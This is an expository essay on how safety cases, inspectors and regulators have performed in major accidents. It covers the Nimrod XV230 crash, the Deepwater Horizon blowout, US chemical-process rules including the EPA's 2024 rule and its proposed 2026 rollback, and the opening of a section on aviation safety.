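Andrew Hopkins thought a safety case would almost certainly have forced Esso to study the hazard that wrecked its Longford plant. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft. The safety case took four years to write and cost more than £400,000. It listed a fire hazard in a compartment beside a fuel tank, and officials classed the hazard as tolerable. On 2 September 2006, about eighteen months after work on the safety case ended, a fire in that compartment destroyed a Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board.

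### Claims, arguments and evidence

Lord Cullen had made the safety case central to offshore regulation after Piper Alpha, and regulations introduced in September 2002 required one for British military aircraft. Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority after the Nimrod crash. The Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* explains how to build a safety case, drawing on the work of Tim Kelly, a safety specialist at the University of York.

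A claim is a statement such as "the crew can put out a fire in this compartment". Evidence is whatever people have observed, measured, tested or calculated. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. According to Kelly, writers often neglect the argument and present a lot of evidence, so readers have to work out what it proves. Each claim also needs a context, since an aircraft that is safe on a routine flight may not be safe while refuelling in the air.

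Suppose a fuel pipe runs through a closed compartment beside a duct that carries hot air. Jones and Wilson (2016), in *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis*, call this a zonal hazard, a danger that one system poses to another because of where they are located. The safety case might claim that fuel in this compartment will not cause a fire that destroys the aircraft. Its writers would then divide this claim into smaller ones until each rests on something an engineer can check. The table illustrates this breakdown.

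| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel seldom gets into the compartment | Pipe couplings rarely leak, and fuel released elsewhere cannot run in | The fleet's leak records; a test that traces where released fuel goes |
| Fuel that gets in will not ignite | Insulation keeps every exposed surface cool enough | Temperatures measured in flight; a recent inspection of the insulation |
| The crew can put out a fire | Detectors and extinguishers cover the compartment | An inspection of the aircraft itself; tests of both systems |

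The three claims may share a cause of failure, like the barriers on a petrol tank, because age can loosen couplings and wear out insulation at the same time.

The table shows a sceptical reader what to check. A drawing proves only that a designer meant to install an extinguisher, so someone has to look in the compartment to confirm it is there. An inspection record goes out of date unless staff keep inspecting, which is why the manual counts continuing activities, as well as documents, as evidence.

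A whole aircraft needs many such claims. Engineers often draw them as a tree of boxes in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram method that Kelly helped develop, and summarise the result in a safety case report. Kelly warns that a report can exist without any real safety case behind it.

### The loss of XV230

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who had represented survivors of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, led the government's inquiry into the crash and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He described the aircraft's last minutes in a speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013).

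Nimrod XV230 was supporting NATO and Afghan troops over Helmand province and had just refuelled from a tanker. Within 90 seconds, the crew received two warnings almost together, for fire in the bomb bay and smoke elsewhere in the aircraft. The cabin lost pressure within a minute, and within two minutes the camera operator reported flames behind the engines on the right side. The crew declared an emergency and turned for Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach.

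Most of the wreckage later disappeared, so the exact cause is uncertain. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling and escaped through a valve designed to release it. The fuel then ran back along the outside of the fuselage, seeped into the compartment and touched a duct at about 400°C. The next most likely source was a leaking fuel coupling. If the overflow explanation is right, nothing on the aircraft broke, because the valve and the duct both worked as designed.

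The hazard built up in stages. According to the review's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969, mainly to carry hot air for starting the engines. In about 1979 British Aerospace added a cooling unit that drew on the duct and so kept the duct hot during flight. In about 1989 the same company fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. A management-of-change review of that last alteration would have had to cover where overflowing fuel might go, as well as whether the equipment delivered fuel to the tanks.

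Staff also had warnings. They grew used to fuel leaks during the 1970s and 1980s, which Haddon-Cave called a normalization of deviance. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which he thought should have been a "wake up call".

In 1998 an internal review team reported that the Nimrod force was trying to maintain its old level of activity with far fewer people and fewer working aircraft. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Nimrod review, records that officials dismissed the report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The Ministry of Defence then told its logistics branch to cut the cost of its output by 20 per cent in about five years. The replacement aircraft was also late, and without that delay XV230 would probably have left service before September 2006.

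### How the safety case missed the fire

BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. None of the air or ground crew at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base in Scotland, took part, and very few there knew the safety case existed.

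BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the company's reports. The project team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge, also approved the work without reading the reports carefully.

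The project team then reviewed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". This meant H73 was no longer outstanding, and the duct stayed where it was. The team's leader, George Baber, told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable". Army Technology reported that he thought it deserved a higher grade, which would have led to further action.

The safety case addressed all three lines of the fragment above, and the Military Aviation Authority shows that it was badly wrong on each. It put the likelihood of a fuel coupling leak at one per million flying hours. At that rate, a fleet would have to fly 30 million hours to produce the 30 coupling leaks that Nimrods had in 1988, which would mean keeping about 3,400 aircraft in the air day and night for a year. The figure may have applied to each coupling separately, which would bring it closer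 to the 1988 record, but the Authority still considers it far too optimistic. The writers also overlooked the overflow valve, although fuel had come out of it during earlier refuelling and re-entered the fuselage further back.

In assessing the risk of ignition, the safety case described the duct as in use only during engine starts and relied on insulation to keep its surface cool. Crews actually used the duct routinely throughout a flight, and the insulation had gaps, was missing from some sections, and was in poor condition in others. The safety case also cited a fire detection and suppression system, but the compartment had neither detectors nor extinguishers. A pilot could have corrected the statement about the duct, and a mechanic the one about the extinguishers.

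Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. He had the benefit of hindsight, but the hot duct, the leaks and the lack of extinguishers could all have been found beforehand. The accident is weaker evidence for his further view that such documents had become "positively dangerous". The design flaws were much older than the safety case, so the RAF would probably have flown the same aircraft without it. But the safety case's false statement about extinguishers may have discouraged someone from looking further.

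### What Haddon-Cave criticised

Haddon-Cave found that many other military safety cases had similar faults. He set out twelve of these faults in the review and repeated them to nuclear engineers. He was a senior judge by the time of *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), but he remained unusually blunt for one.

Many faults arose because most people involved in the Nimrod work assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after the fleet had flown for 30 years, so they treated the task as paperwork. Like an accident-free decade at a plant, that record proved little about the risk of a rare accident, and much of it dated from before the 1989 refuelling modification. The record also included aircraft lost to other causes and a crew that had ditched in the sea with a fire they could not put out.

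The length of such reports made it hard for a busy manager to pick out serious hazards such as H73. Trivial hazards took up as much space as catastrophic ones, and few people could follow the language. Haddon-Cave attributed some of the length to consultants who wanted to justify their invoices and give the report a "thud factor" when it landed on a desk.

The consultants often knew little about operating or maintaining the aircraft, and some may never have visited one. They worked from old design papers, so they described the aircraft as designed and left out decades of wear. Outsourcing also weakened the customer's oversight. Haddon-Cave concluded that the project team had "outsourced its thinking", and by the time BAE Systems delivered its reports, the team was not asking the questions that would have exposed the gaps.

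Auditors tended to check whether a safety case had gone through the right process rather than whether its contents were true. Staff then put the finished document away. The complete Nimrod safety case was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, near Manchester. The people who flew and repaired the aircraft therefore could not have used it even if they had heard of it.

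Several of these complaints had already come up at the public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which Cullen also led. Two trains collided in west London in October 1999, killing 31 people. Railway companies had to produce safety cases too, and witnesses told Cullen that these were becoming bureaucratic and that companies wrote them mainly to satisfy the regulations. An assistant chief inspector of railways called the use of outside consultants "completely ineffective". Major Holden, a former inspector, complained that audits "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Some senior executives admitted they were surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions had been. Cullen reported in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case began.

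### The "risk case"

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", because the old name encouraged people to assume that the system was safe. A risk case would be short, proportionate and easy to understand. The armed services or their regulator would write it themselves, with a major role for the people who operated and maintained the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have its own risk case, supported by a single register of risks, and staff would keep the case up to date throughout the aircraft's life.

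He took part of this from Kelly and John McDermid, also of the University of York. They advised that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control and identify where they are not. For an old aircraft, they thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case it should have had when new. They thought it better to start from how crews use the aircraft now, find the worst hazards and decide what to spend money on.

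On the Nimrod, this approach would have put hazard H73 near the front of a short document read by people who knew the duct was hot. But a short risk case still depends on someone having done the long analysis well, since a writer can leave out a hazard as easily as bury it in detail. Haddon-Cave also proposed that the regulator should own the risk case. The regulator would then be judging its own work, which is hard to reconcile with his demand for independent regulation.

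### Does arguing for safety bias the result?

In January 2008, before the review appeared, Kelly published "Are Safety Cases Working?", an article describing seven traps. Haddon-Cave thought it should be compulsory reading. Some of the traps, such as treating the document as the goal and never opening it again, closely match the Nimrod faults.

Engineers write what Kelly calls an "apologetic safety case" after the design is final. If they discover a serious fault, a redesign may be too expensive or embarrassing, so they explain why the fault is acceptable. Another trap is to simplify the truth, for example by stating in a box that all hazards are under control and referring the reader to the hazard log, where the hazards are much less neatly resolved. Writers may also copy a structure that a regulator accepted before, without checking whether it fits the new system.

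Kelly, who had helped develop the notation, also warned that readers can mistake an elaborate diagram for a good argument. Companies had learned to hire people to write safety cases, but he saw a shortage of reviewers skilled enough to find the weak claims in them.

All these are faults of execution, which better staff and an earlier start could reduce. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the method itself. She argues that a team asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and discount the rest, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. If she is right, hiring better writers would mainly make safety cases more persuasive.

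*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely resemble Haddon-Cave's, but he drew a different conclusion from them. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the Nimrod report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident, but Haddon-Cave blamed the way people had produced the Nimrod safety case. In his 2017 speech he called safety cases "invaluable tools in modern risk management", but added that they could become a comfort blanket.

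Leveson would instead have regulators require a specific process. In *NYTimes*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) argued that confirmation bias does not arise under such a rule because the company doesn't choose what information to give the regulator. That claim seems too strong, since BP's legally required hazard analyses at Texas City still missed the danger of overfilling the tower. A required process limits what a company can leave out, but people still have to judge which events are credible.

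Other engineers doubted that confirmation bias was specific to safety cases. Ladkin (2014), in the same discussion, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs did not suffer from it badly. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another message on the list, a contributor knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regulation, and saw no systematic bias among the assessors. These are professional impressions, and people are poor at noticing bias in themselves and their colleagues. Hobbs (2015), however, concluded from earlier research in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write.

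The most promising response is to have a separate team argue the opposing case. If one team claims that the insulation will prevent a fire, another team, with access to the aircraft and no stake in the result, tries to show that it won't. QinetiQ was supposed to provide some of that challenge, and its failure shows that appointing an independent adviser achieves little if the adviser does not read the reports.

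### Evidence that safety cases work

Researchers have written much about how to structure and review safety cases but have seldom tested whether they prevent accidents. Habli, Hawkins and Alexander (2021), in *Safety Cases*, observe that supporters have mostly relied on theory and plausible common-sense arguments. Habli and colleagues reject some objections, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They also point out that most other safety activities have not been proven effective either, so the lack of proof is not a reason to single out safety cases.

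Zotov (2021) is more confident, writing in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* that recurring major accidents in the North Sea stopped after the safety-case regime began. The timing is encouraging, but the regulator and the operators' equipment also changed after Piper Alpha, so the comparison cannot show how much safety cases contributed.

Safety cases could plausibly help prevent accidents, because a team that must explain why a compartment will not catch fire has a reason to find out whether it contains an extinguisher. But the Nimrod team had the same reason and did not look. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists two further criticisms: safety cases depend on the surrounding culture of regulation, and they represent uncertainty poorly. On present evidence, the safety case is best regarded as a useful way to organise an investigation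 that someone still has to carry out.

### What British military aviation changed

The government accepted almost all of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. It formed the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010, and the new regulator issued its rules in August 2011, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Named "duty holders" in military aviation are now personally responsible for the risks to life from the aircraft under their command.

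The name "risk case" did not replace "safety case". The Military Aviation Authority's *RA1205 Issue 8* requires a safety case for every aircraft on the military register. Once an aircraft enters service, the duty holder responsible for operating it owns the safety case, and the regulator stays separate. This departs from Haddon-Cave's wording but avoids the conflict in his proposal. The manual still suggests that the main claim be that the aircraft is "safe to operate" and "operated safely", so writers continue to start from the conclusion he distrusted.

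Nearly ten years after the review, the Military Aviation Authority's audits found that people still understood safety cases poorly, especially when buying new aircraft, and that some safety cases were merely collections of evidence with no argument connecting it. Its *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* announced a revised rule in February 2019. The safety case now has to begin while the aircraft is still a concept, when design changes are cheap, and continue through purchase, test flying and service. The Authority supplies no template, because it does not want people to fill one in without thinking.

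## Deepwater Horizon and the role of inspectors

QinetiQ, a hired adviser, approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports behind it. Government inspectors have more power, and can usually demand entry, fine a company or stop the work. But they find hazards only at the sites they visit, and before 2005 American inspectors rarely visited the plants where an explosion could kill many people.

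### Choosing sites by injury rate

In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips 66 chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. OSHA reported to the president that petrochemical plants had lower injury rates than the rest of manufacturing, so choosing sites by injury rate would steer inspectors away from them. OSHA promised to take the risk of catastrophe into account. For its 1992 process safety standard, it planned inspections lasting weeks or months, in which specialists would read a plant's documents and then compare them with the plant.

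OSHA rarely carried out these inspections. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that from 1995 to March 2005, federal inspectors made nine planned inspections in the industries OSHA had singled out, none of them at an oil refinery. State agencies made 48, six of them at refineries. At that combined pace, inspecting all 2,816 facilities in those industries once would have taken about 500 years. Federal inspectors also made 77 unplanned visits, but these followed accidents, complaints or referrals and were usually narrower.

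In the 1990s OSHA began collecting injury data for individual sites. This helped it target ordinary hazards and probably gave injury rates more weight in its choice of sites. Texas City's injury rate was a third of the industry average. In the 20 years before the explosion, OSHA recorded ten deaths there, made one planned process safety inspection, in 1998, and collected $77,860 in penalties, or less than $4,000 a year.

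The CSB compared OSHA's effort with that of other inspectorates.

| Inspectorate | Specialist staff | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Federal OSHA | One fully trained team of three or four, according to an official in Houston | Nine planned inspections in ten years |
| Michigan | Two inspectors | 2,800 facilities |
| Contra Costa County, California | Five engineers | 48 facilities, each inspected every three years |
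| Britain | 105 inspectors | Every major-hazard site within five years; 80 to 150 days a year at each of nine refineries |

The figures measure effort and are weak evidence of results. The Buncefield explosion happened under the British regime, and Contra Costa County had a major refinery fire in 2012.

### The pressure test

After Texas City, BP's new chief executive promised to focus "like a laser" on safe operations, and the company wrote a new operating management system. The next major test of BP's safety management came on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig the company had hired from Transocean to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico.

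On 20 April 2010 the crew was preparing to seal the well so that another rig could come later to produce its oil. Heavy drilling mud had been holding back the oil and gas. Once the crew replaced the mud with lighter seawater, the cement at the bottom of the well would have to hold them back instead. A negative pressure test checks whether the cement can do this. The crew lowers the pressure above the cement and closes the well. If the cement is sound, nothing flows and the pressure stays at zero.

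The pressure in the drill pipe rose again each time the crew bled it off, finally reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew then repeated the test on the kill line, a narrower pipe into the same well, and saw no flow for 30 minutes. Two open pipes into the same space should have given matching results, so one reading had to be misleading. A rig supervisor reportedly attributed the high reading to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid higher up pressed on the fluid below. BP's representatives accepted the explanation, and by about 8 pm everyone treated the test as a success.

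The explanation was wrong. Oil and gas were entering the well within an hour, and the rig exploded at about 9.49 pm, killing 11 people. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves and blades on the seabed, should have cut the drill pipe and closed the well, but it failed to seal the well, and oil flowed for 87 days. Four years later, according to Polson, the CSB reported that drillers and regulators still misunderstood the limits of blowout preventers.

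President Obama appointed a National Commission to investigate. Its report, *Deep Water* (2011), found that neither BP nor Transocean had a written procedure for running or interpreting the test, or had formally trained its staff to do so. Federal rules did not require the test. Operators at Texas City had departed from a procedure, but the Deepwater Horizon crew had none to follow when the well's safety depended on one reading.

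In December 2009, another Transocean crew nearly lost control of a well in the North Sea. The well had passed a pressure test, so the crew had stopped watching it closely. Transocean prepared a presentation on the lessons and sent an advisory to its North Sea fleet, but the Commission found no sign that the Deepwater Horizon's crew received either.

### BP's system on Transocean's rig

BP's new system reached its Gulf of Mexico business around the end of 2009. But BP left safety on hired rigs largely to the contractor's system, and the two companies wrote a "bridging document" to connect their arrangements. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the document covered personal safety matters, such as the height at which workers needed fall protection, but not loss of well control.

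It was reasonable to divide the work, because Transocean knew its rig better than BP did, but decisions that involved both companies were a source of danger. BP designed the well and planned its temporary abandonment, while Transocean's crew carried out the plan and monitored the pressure. BP changed the plan several times between 12 and 20 April, and the National Commission found no evidence that the changes went through a formal risk assessment or management-of-change review.

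BP's auditors found 390 overdue maintenance jobs on the rig in September 2009. On the day of the explosion, four managers from BP and Transocean were on board, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury.

Transocean measured safety in much the same way when it set bonuses. It had withheld executives' bonuses for 2009 after four deaths. Nine of the 11 people killed on the Deepwater Horizon in 2010 were its employees, yet its annual statement to shareholders called that year "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Executives received part of their safety bonus, and after a public outcry they gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

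A company can earn such a bonus despite several deaths because deaths are a small share of recorded injuries. Suppose it has 18,000 workers and records 180 injuries a year, or one for every 100 workers. Nine deaths would add only 5 per cent to that total, and a modest fall in cuts and sprains would offset them. Insurance Journal (2012) reported the CSB's finding that BP, Transocean, trade associations and American regulators all judged offshore safety largely by such data. The CSB's investigators preferred to track overdue checks on critical equipment and how crews responded when a well began to flow. Either measure would have drawn attention to the risk of a blowout, but the crew would still have needed to know how to interpret the pressure test.

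### What the regulator had examined

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, approved BP's plans and inspected the rig. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars in royalties, much as Britain's energy department had both promoted and regulated North Sea oil production before Piper Alpha. The agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf.

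The Minerals Management Service's last inspection of the Deepwater Horizon, on 1 April 2010, found no violations. Inspectors worked from a checklist of specific requirements, which included only tests mentioned in the rules. The agency also did not always enforce the rules it had. An engineer who had approved BP's drilling permit testified that he had not asked for proof that the blowout preventer could cut the pipe, because nobody had told him to look for it.

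The agency had also approved BP's plan for responding to a spill in the Gulf. The plan was a good example of what Lee Clarke calls a "fantasy document." It discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, and listed a wildlife expert who had died years earlier.

There was also evidence that the regulator had come to serve the companies it regulated, a problem known as capture. The department's inspector general reported in 2010 that inspectors at one Louisiana office had accepted gifts from the industry, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with it. But corruption does not seem necessary to explain what happened at Macondo, because an honest inspector with the same checklist would also have passed the rig.

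### Required systems and hired auditors

In 2009 the Interior Department proposed a mandatory safety management rule covering four elements, and much of the industry objected that its voluntary programme was enough. Within six months of the blowout, the department issued a broader rule that required offshore operators to have a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS). Each system had to include hazard analysis, management of change, mechanical integrity, audits and the other elements of the industry's recommended practice. Revisions in 2013 gave workers the authority to stop dangerous work and required independent auditors.

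*The Role of the Regulator* (Weaver, 2014) explains that SEMS borrows the main principle of the North Sea safety case, that each company must identify and minimise its own major hazards. But a North Sea operator needs the regulator to accept its safety case before it can operate, while an American operator keeps its SEMS programme and hires someone to audit it.

Relying on auditors paid by the operators costs the government relatively little and lets a small inspectorate reach many companies. But this means the auditor is paid by the company it audits, and the Center for Offshore Safety, which accredits auditors, is part of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying body. The National Commission had warned against giving the Institute a role in policing safety. An operator can also comply fully with SEMS while its risk remains high, because the rule requires every element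 to be in place but sets no general duty to reduce risk as far as practicable.

Six years after the blowout, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) concluded that the new rules neither put enough responsibility on companies to reduce risk nor gave the regulator enough power to intervene before an accident. It found that "a culture of minimal regulatory compliance continues". The department had at least separated safety from leasing by breaking up the old agency. According to the National Academies, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over offshore safety in October 2011. The Trump administration later moved to reunify the offshore regulators.

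### Safety cases and expert inspectors

Australia, like Britain, requires safety cases. Norway sets performance goals and supervises companies' management systems, but does not require a single document called a safety case. In all three countries, the company chooses its precautions and a specialist regulator questions those choices. The National Commission recommended that the United States adopt a similar approach.

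Its most striking evidence was that from 2004 to 2009 American offshore workers died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked. The comparison is useful because many of the same companies operated in both places. But most offshore deaths come from falls, lifting and transport, and injury rates of this kind had given a misleading picture of safety at Texas City and on the Deepwater Horizon. The difference suggests that European regulators oversaw ordinary work better, but it is only weak evidence about blowouts.

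The record on blowouts is mixed. In August 2009 the Montara well off north-western Australia blew out and leaked for more than ten weeks. Australia had a specialist national safety regulator and required safety cases, but a small department of the Northern Territory government was responsible for the integrity of this well. An inquiry found that the department had approved the operator's plans with little scrutiny. Australia then made the national regulator responsible for wells too. In May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, Statoil came close to a blowout on Norway's Gullfaks C platform, and the Norwegian regulator found serious faults in how the company had planned the well.

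These cases do not refute the approach, since Montara fell into a gap in it and Gullfaks C ended without a disaster, but they show how much it depends on the regulator's staff. An inspector who questions a well design has to understand it nearly as well as the company's engineers, who usually earn more. After a 2010 refinery fire in Washington state, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that the state regularly compare its inspectors' pay with the refineries' so that it could recruit and keep qualified people. The recommendation is still listed in the board's *Open Recommendations for PSM modernization*. Britain charges offshore companies for its inspectors' time, which reduces the cost to taxpayers.

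Regulators who supervise companies closely can also become too trusting. Norway's auditor general reported in 2019 that the offshore regulator did not do enough to check whether companies had corrected the faults it found. The regulator had competent staff, legal powers and a good reputation, but in some cases it relied on the company's word that it had made the repair.

### Richmond and safer equipment

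On 6 August 2012 a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A cloud of vapour engulfed 19 employees, who all escaped before or just after it caught fire. About 15,000 people in nearby towns sought medical treatment.

Richmond is in Contra Costa County, whose five engineers the CSB had cited as a model in 2007. Inspections every three years were evidently not enough. Over the previous decade, Chevron's own specialists had recommended inspecting every section of such piping or replacing it with a more resistant steel, but managers had done neither for this pipe. The law required Chevron to analyse the hazard but did not require it to choose the more resistant steel.

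The CSB therefore asked California to require safer design "to the greatest extent feasible". This request is based on a hierarchy of controls. The best control removes or reduces the hazard, for example by using a less toxic chemical or a metal that does not corrode. Passive barriers such as a retaining wall come next, followed by active ones such as alarms and automatic valves. Procedures come last because they depend on someone following them every time.

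California's refinery rule took effect in October 2017. Refineries must work through the hierarchy of hazard controls, study how their equipment corrodes and cracks, and assess the effects of reorganisations and staffing cuts. A company can reject a safety recommendation as infeasible, but not because of cost alone. Before the rule took effect, the RAND Corporation estimated that it would cost refineries about $58 million a year. RAND also estimated that the 2015 explosion at Torrance had cost California drivers $2.4 billion through higher petrol prices. On those figures, the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one such accident every 40 years.

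It is unknown whether replacing equipment prevents major accidents. California has fewer than 20 refineries, too few to show a change in their frequency within a decade, and large fires have continued, including at Martinez in February 2025 and El Segundo in October 2025. Replacing equipment can also shift risk, since a new process brings unfamiliar hazards and the construction work is dangerous. But an inspector can see whether a company has replaced a pipe far more easily than whether its staff will follow a procedure at night.

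### The EPA's 2024 rule

The federal government has gone back and forth on the same question for a decade. In 2017 the EPA required refineries, chemical plants and paper mills to study safer technology, and required companies to hire outside auditors after an accident. It withdrew both requirements in 2019, before most of the 2017 rule had taken effect, according to EPA records. It restored and strengthened them in March 2024.

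The 2024 rule requires all refineries and chemical plants with the more hazardous processes to study safer alternatives. After each study, 662 facilities must also adopt at least one safer measure, because they are within a mile of a similar plant, are refineries that use highly toxic hydrogen fluoride to make petrol, or have had a recent accident. One reportable accident triggers an outside audit, and employees gain the authority to stop dangerous work. Companies have until 10 May 2027 to comply with most of these requirements.

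In February 2026 the EPA proposed to undo most of it. The agency's *Fact Sheet* lists the provisions it would remove, including the stop-work authority and the duty to adopt safer measures. Only newly built processes would need a study of alternatives. The agency proposed either dropping the audit requirement or limiting it to facilities with two accidents in five years and ending it after ten years.

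The strongest argument for the rollback in the EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) is cost. Adopting safer measures would cost companies about $169 million a year, two-thirds of the cost of the whole 2024 rule. The studies that must come first bring the total for the 662 facilities to $209 million. Accidents at those facilities cost an average of $278 million a year from 2014 to 2023, so the requirement would have to prevent about three-quarters of that damage to break even. However, the damage estimate omits some kinds of harm and doesn't account for the risk of a catastrophe that happened not to occur in those ten years.

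That omission is large. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by Earthjustice, an environmental group that opposes the rollback, counts 20,150 people injured or seeking treatment after accidents at regulated facilities since 2004. The Richmond fire alone would account for about three-quarters of them, and it happened two years before the EPA's ten-year period began.

The EPA also argues that existing programmes work. Reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, a drop too large to be chance. The agency adds that 72 per cent of the 662 facilities had no accident from 2019 to 2023, and infers that most manage their risks well. That inference is weak, for the same reason that a decade without an accident proves little about one plant. It also conflicts with the EPA's own figures, which show that in 2023 the 662 made up 6 per cent of all facilities but had 35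 of the 81 accidents, or 43 per cent. Some of this excess is expected, because a past accident is one way to enter the group, but the 2024 rule was plainly aimed at the right facilities.

The figures on repeat accidents also cast doubt on delaying audits until a facility's second accident. Of 801 facilities that had an accident between 2004 and 2013, 35 per cent had another within ten years. Among all regulated facilities, only about 6 per cent had any accident from 2014 to 2023. One accident is therefore a strong warning, and the audits are cheap, at no more than $7.5 million a year nationwide. The EPA's better objection is that it has no measurements showing that outside auditors improve compliance more than a company's own auditors do.

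It makes the same complaint about safer technology. The closest evidence comes from New Jersey, which has long required similar studies. In 2019 the EPA concluded that accident rates in places with such rules were no lower than elsewhere. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey's relevant industries had too few accidents, zero to two a year, to support any conclusion. The 2022 conclusion seems right. Waiting for proof from accident counts would rule out almost any measure against rare disasters, and the 2024 rule cannot have produced results before companies have to obey it.

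The EPA would rely on enforcement instead of general requirements, inspecting facilities that have had accidents and ordering safer equipment where it finds poor programmes. This could work well with enough inspectors, but in June 2026 a House committee passed a spending bill that would cut the agency's enforcement budget by $169 million, nearly half, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *House Committee Passes Spending Bill With Historic Number of Attacks on Environment* (2026). The approach also starts only after an accident, so it would not prevent a disaster like Bhopal if that were a facility's first accident.

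The law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) said in August that a final rule was likely later in the year. The EPA does not appear to have issued one by early December 2026, so the 2024 rule was still law, and its main deadlines were five months away.

### OSHA and the Chemical Safety Board

OSHA's standard has changed far less. After Texas City, the agency ran a special programme of refinery inspections, which addressed part of the earlier neglect. It began work on a revision of the standard in 2013, after a fertiliser explosion in West, Texas, killed 15 people, and consulted small businesses in 2016, but has not completed it. In 2007, because of what happened at BP, the CSB requested that companies review the risks of mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts. That request remains open, as does one from 2002 to cover more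 chemicals that can react violently. The EPA now gives consistency with OSHA as a reason for weakening its own rule, which would make a standard from 1992 the benchmark for both agencies.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which produced much of the evidence on Texas City, Macondo and Richmond, may be abolished. The Trump administration proposed ending its funding for 2026, arguing that it duplicated the work of the EPA and OSHA. Congress kept it open, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026), but the board's *Budget Request FY 2027* records a second proposal to eliminate it.

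The CSB can investigate different things from OSHA and the EPA, so it does not simply duplicate their work. OSHA and the EPA look mainly for violations of their own rules and have little reason to publicise failures in their own inspections. The count of OSHA's nine planned inspections came from the CSB.

On 26 May 2026 a chemical tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. CSB investigators went to the site, but OPB (2026) reported that under the president's budget their money might run out before they finished. A House draft restored the board's $14 million, and in July the local member of Congress asked the Senate to support it (Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, *Gluesenkamp Perez Urges Senate to Fund the Independent Watchdog Chemical Safety Board*, 2026). The board was still at work in late November, when it renewed its call for valves that operators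 can close from a safe distance, which were missing in three disasters in 2019 (Bureaucracy Times, *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards*, 2026). Its recommendations to the EPA and OSHA on these valves had been open for more than two years.

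## Safety management in aviation and at Boeing

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated air accidents since 1967. Its investigations are one of several safeguards in addition to airlines' written safety management systems. Most of these safeguards are older than the systems, and they rely heavily on people outside the airline.

### How airlines learn from flights

The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does that, so NTSB investigators are free to criticise the regulator as well as the airline. International rules require every country to investigate accidents to prevent more of them, without assigning blame. Many countries do this badly. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that investigators had completed only 63 per cent of reports on accidents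 from 2019 to 2023 as the rules require, and only 19 per cent in Africa.

Incident reports can reveal a hazard before anyone dies. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. In 1976, the FAA and NASA set up a national system to share such reports.

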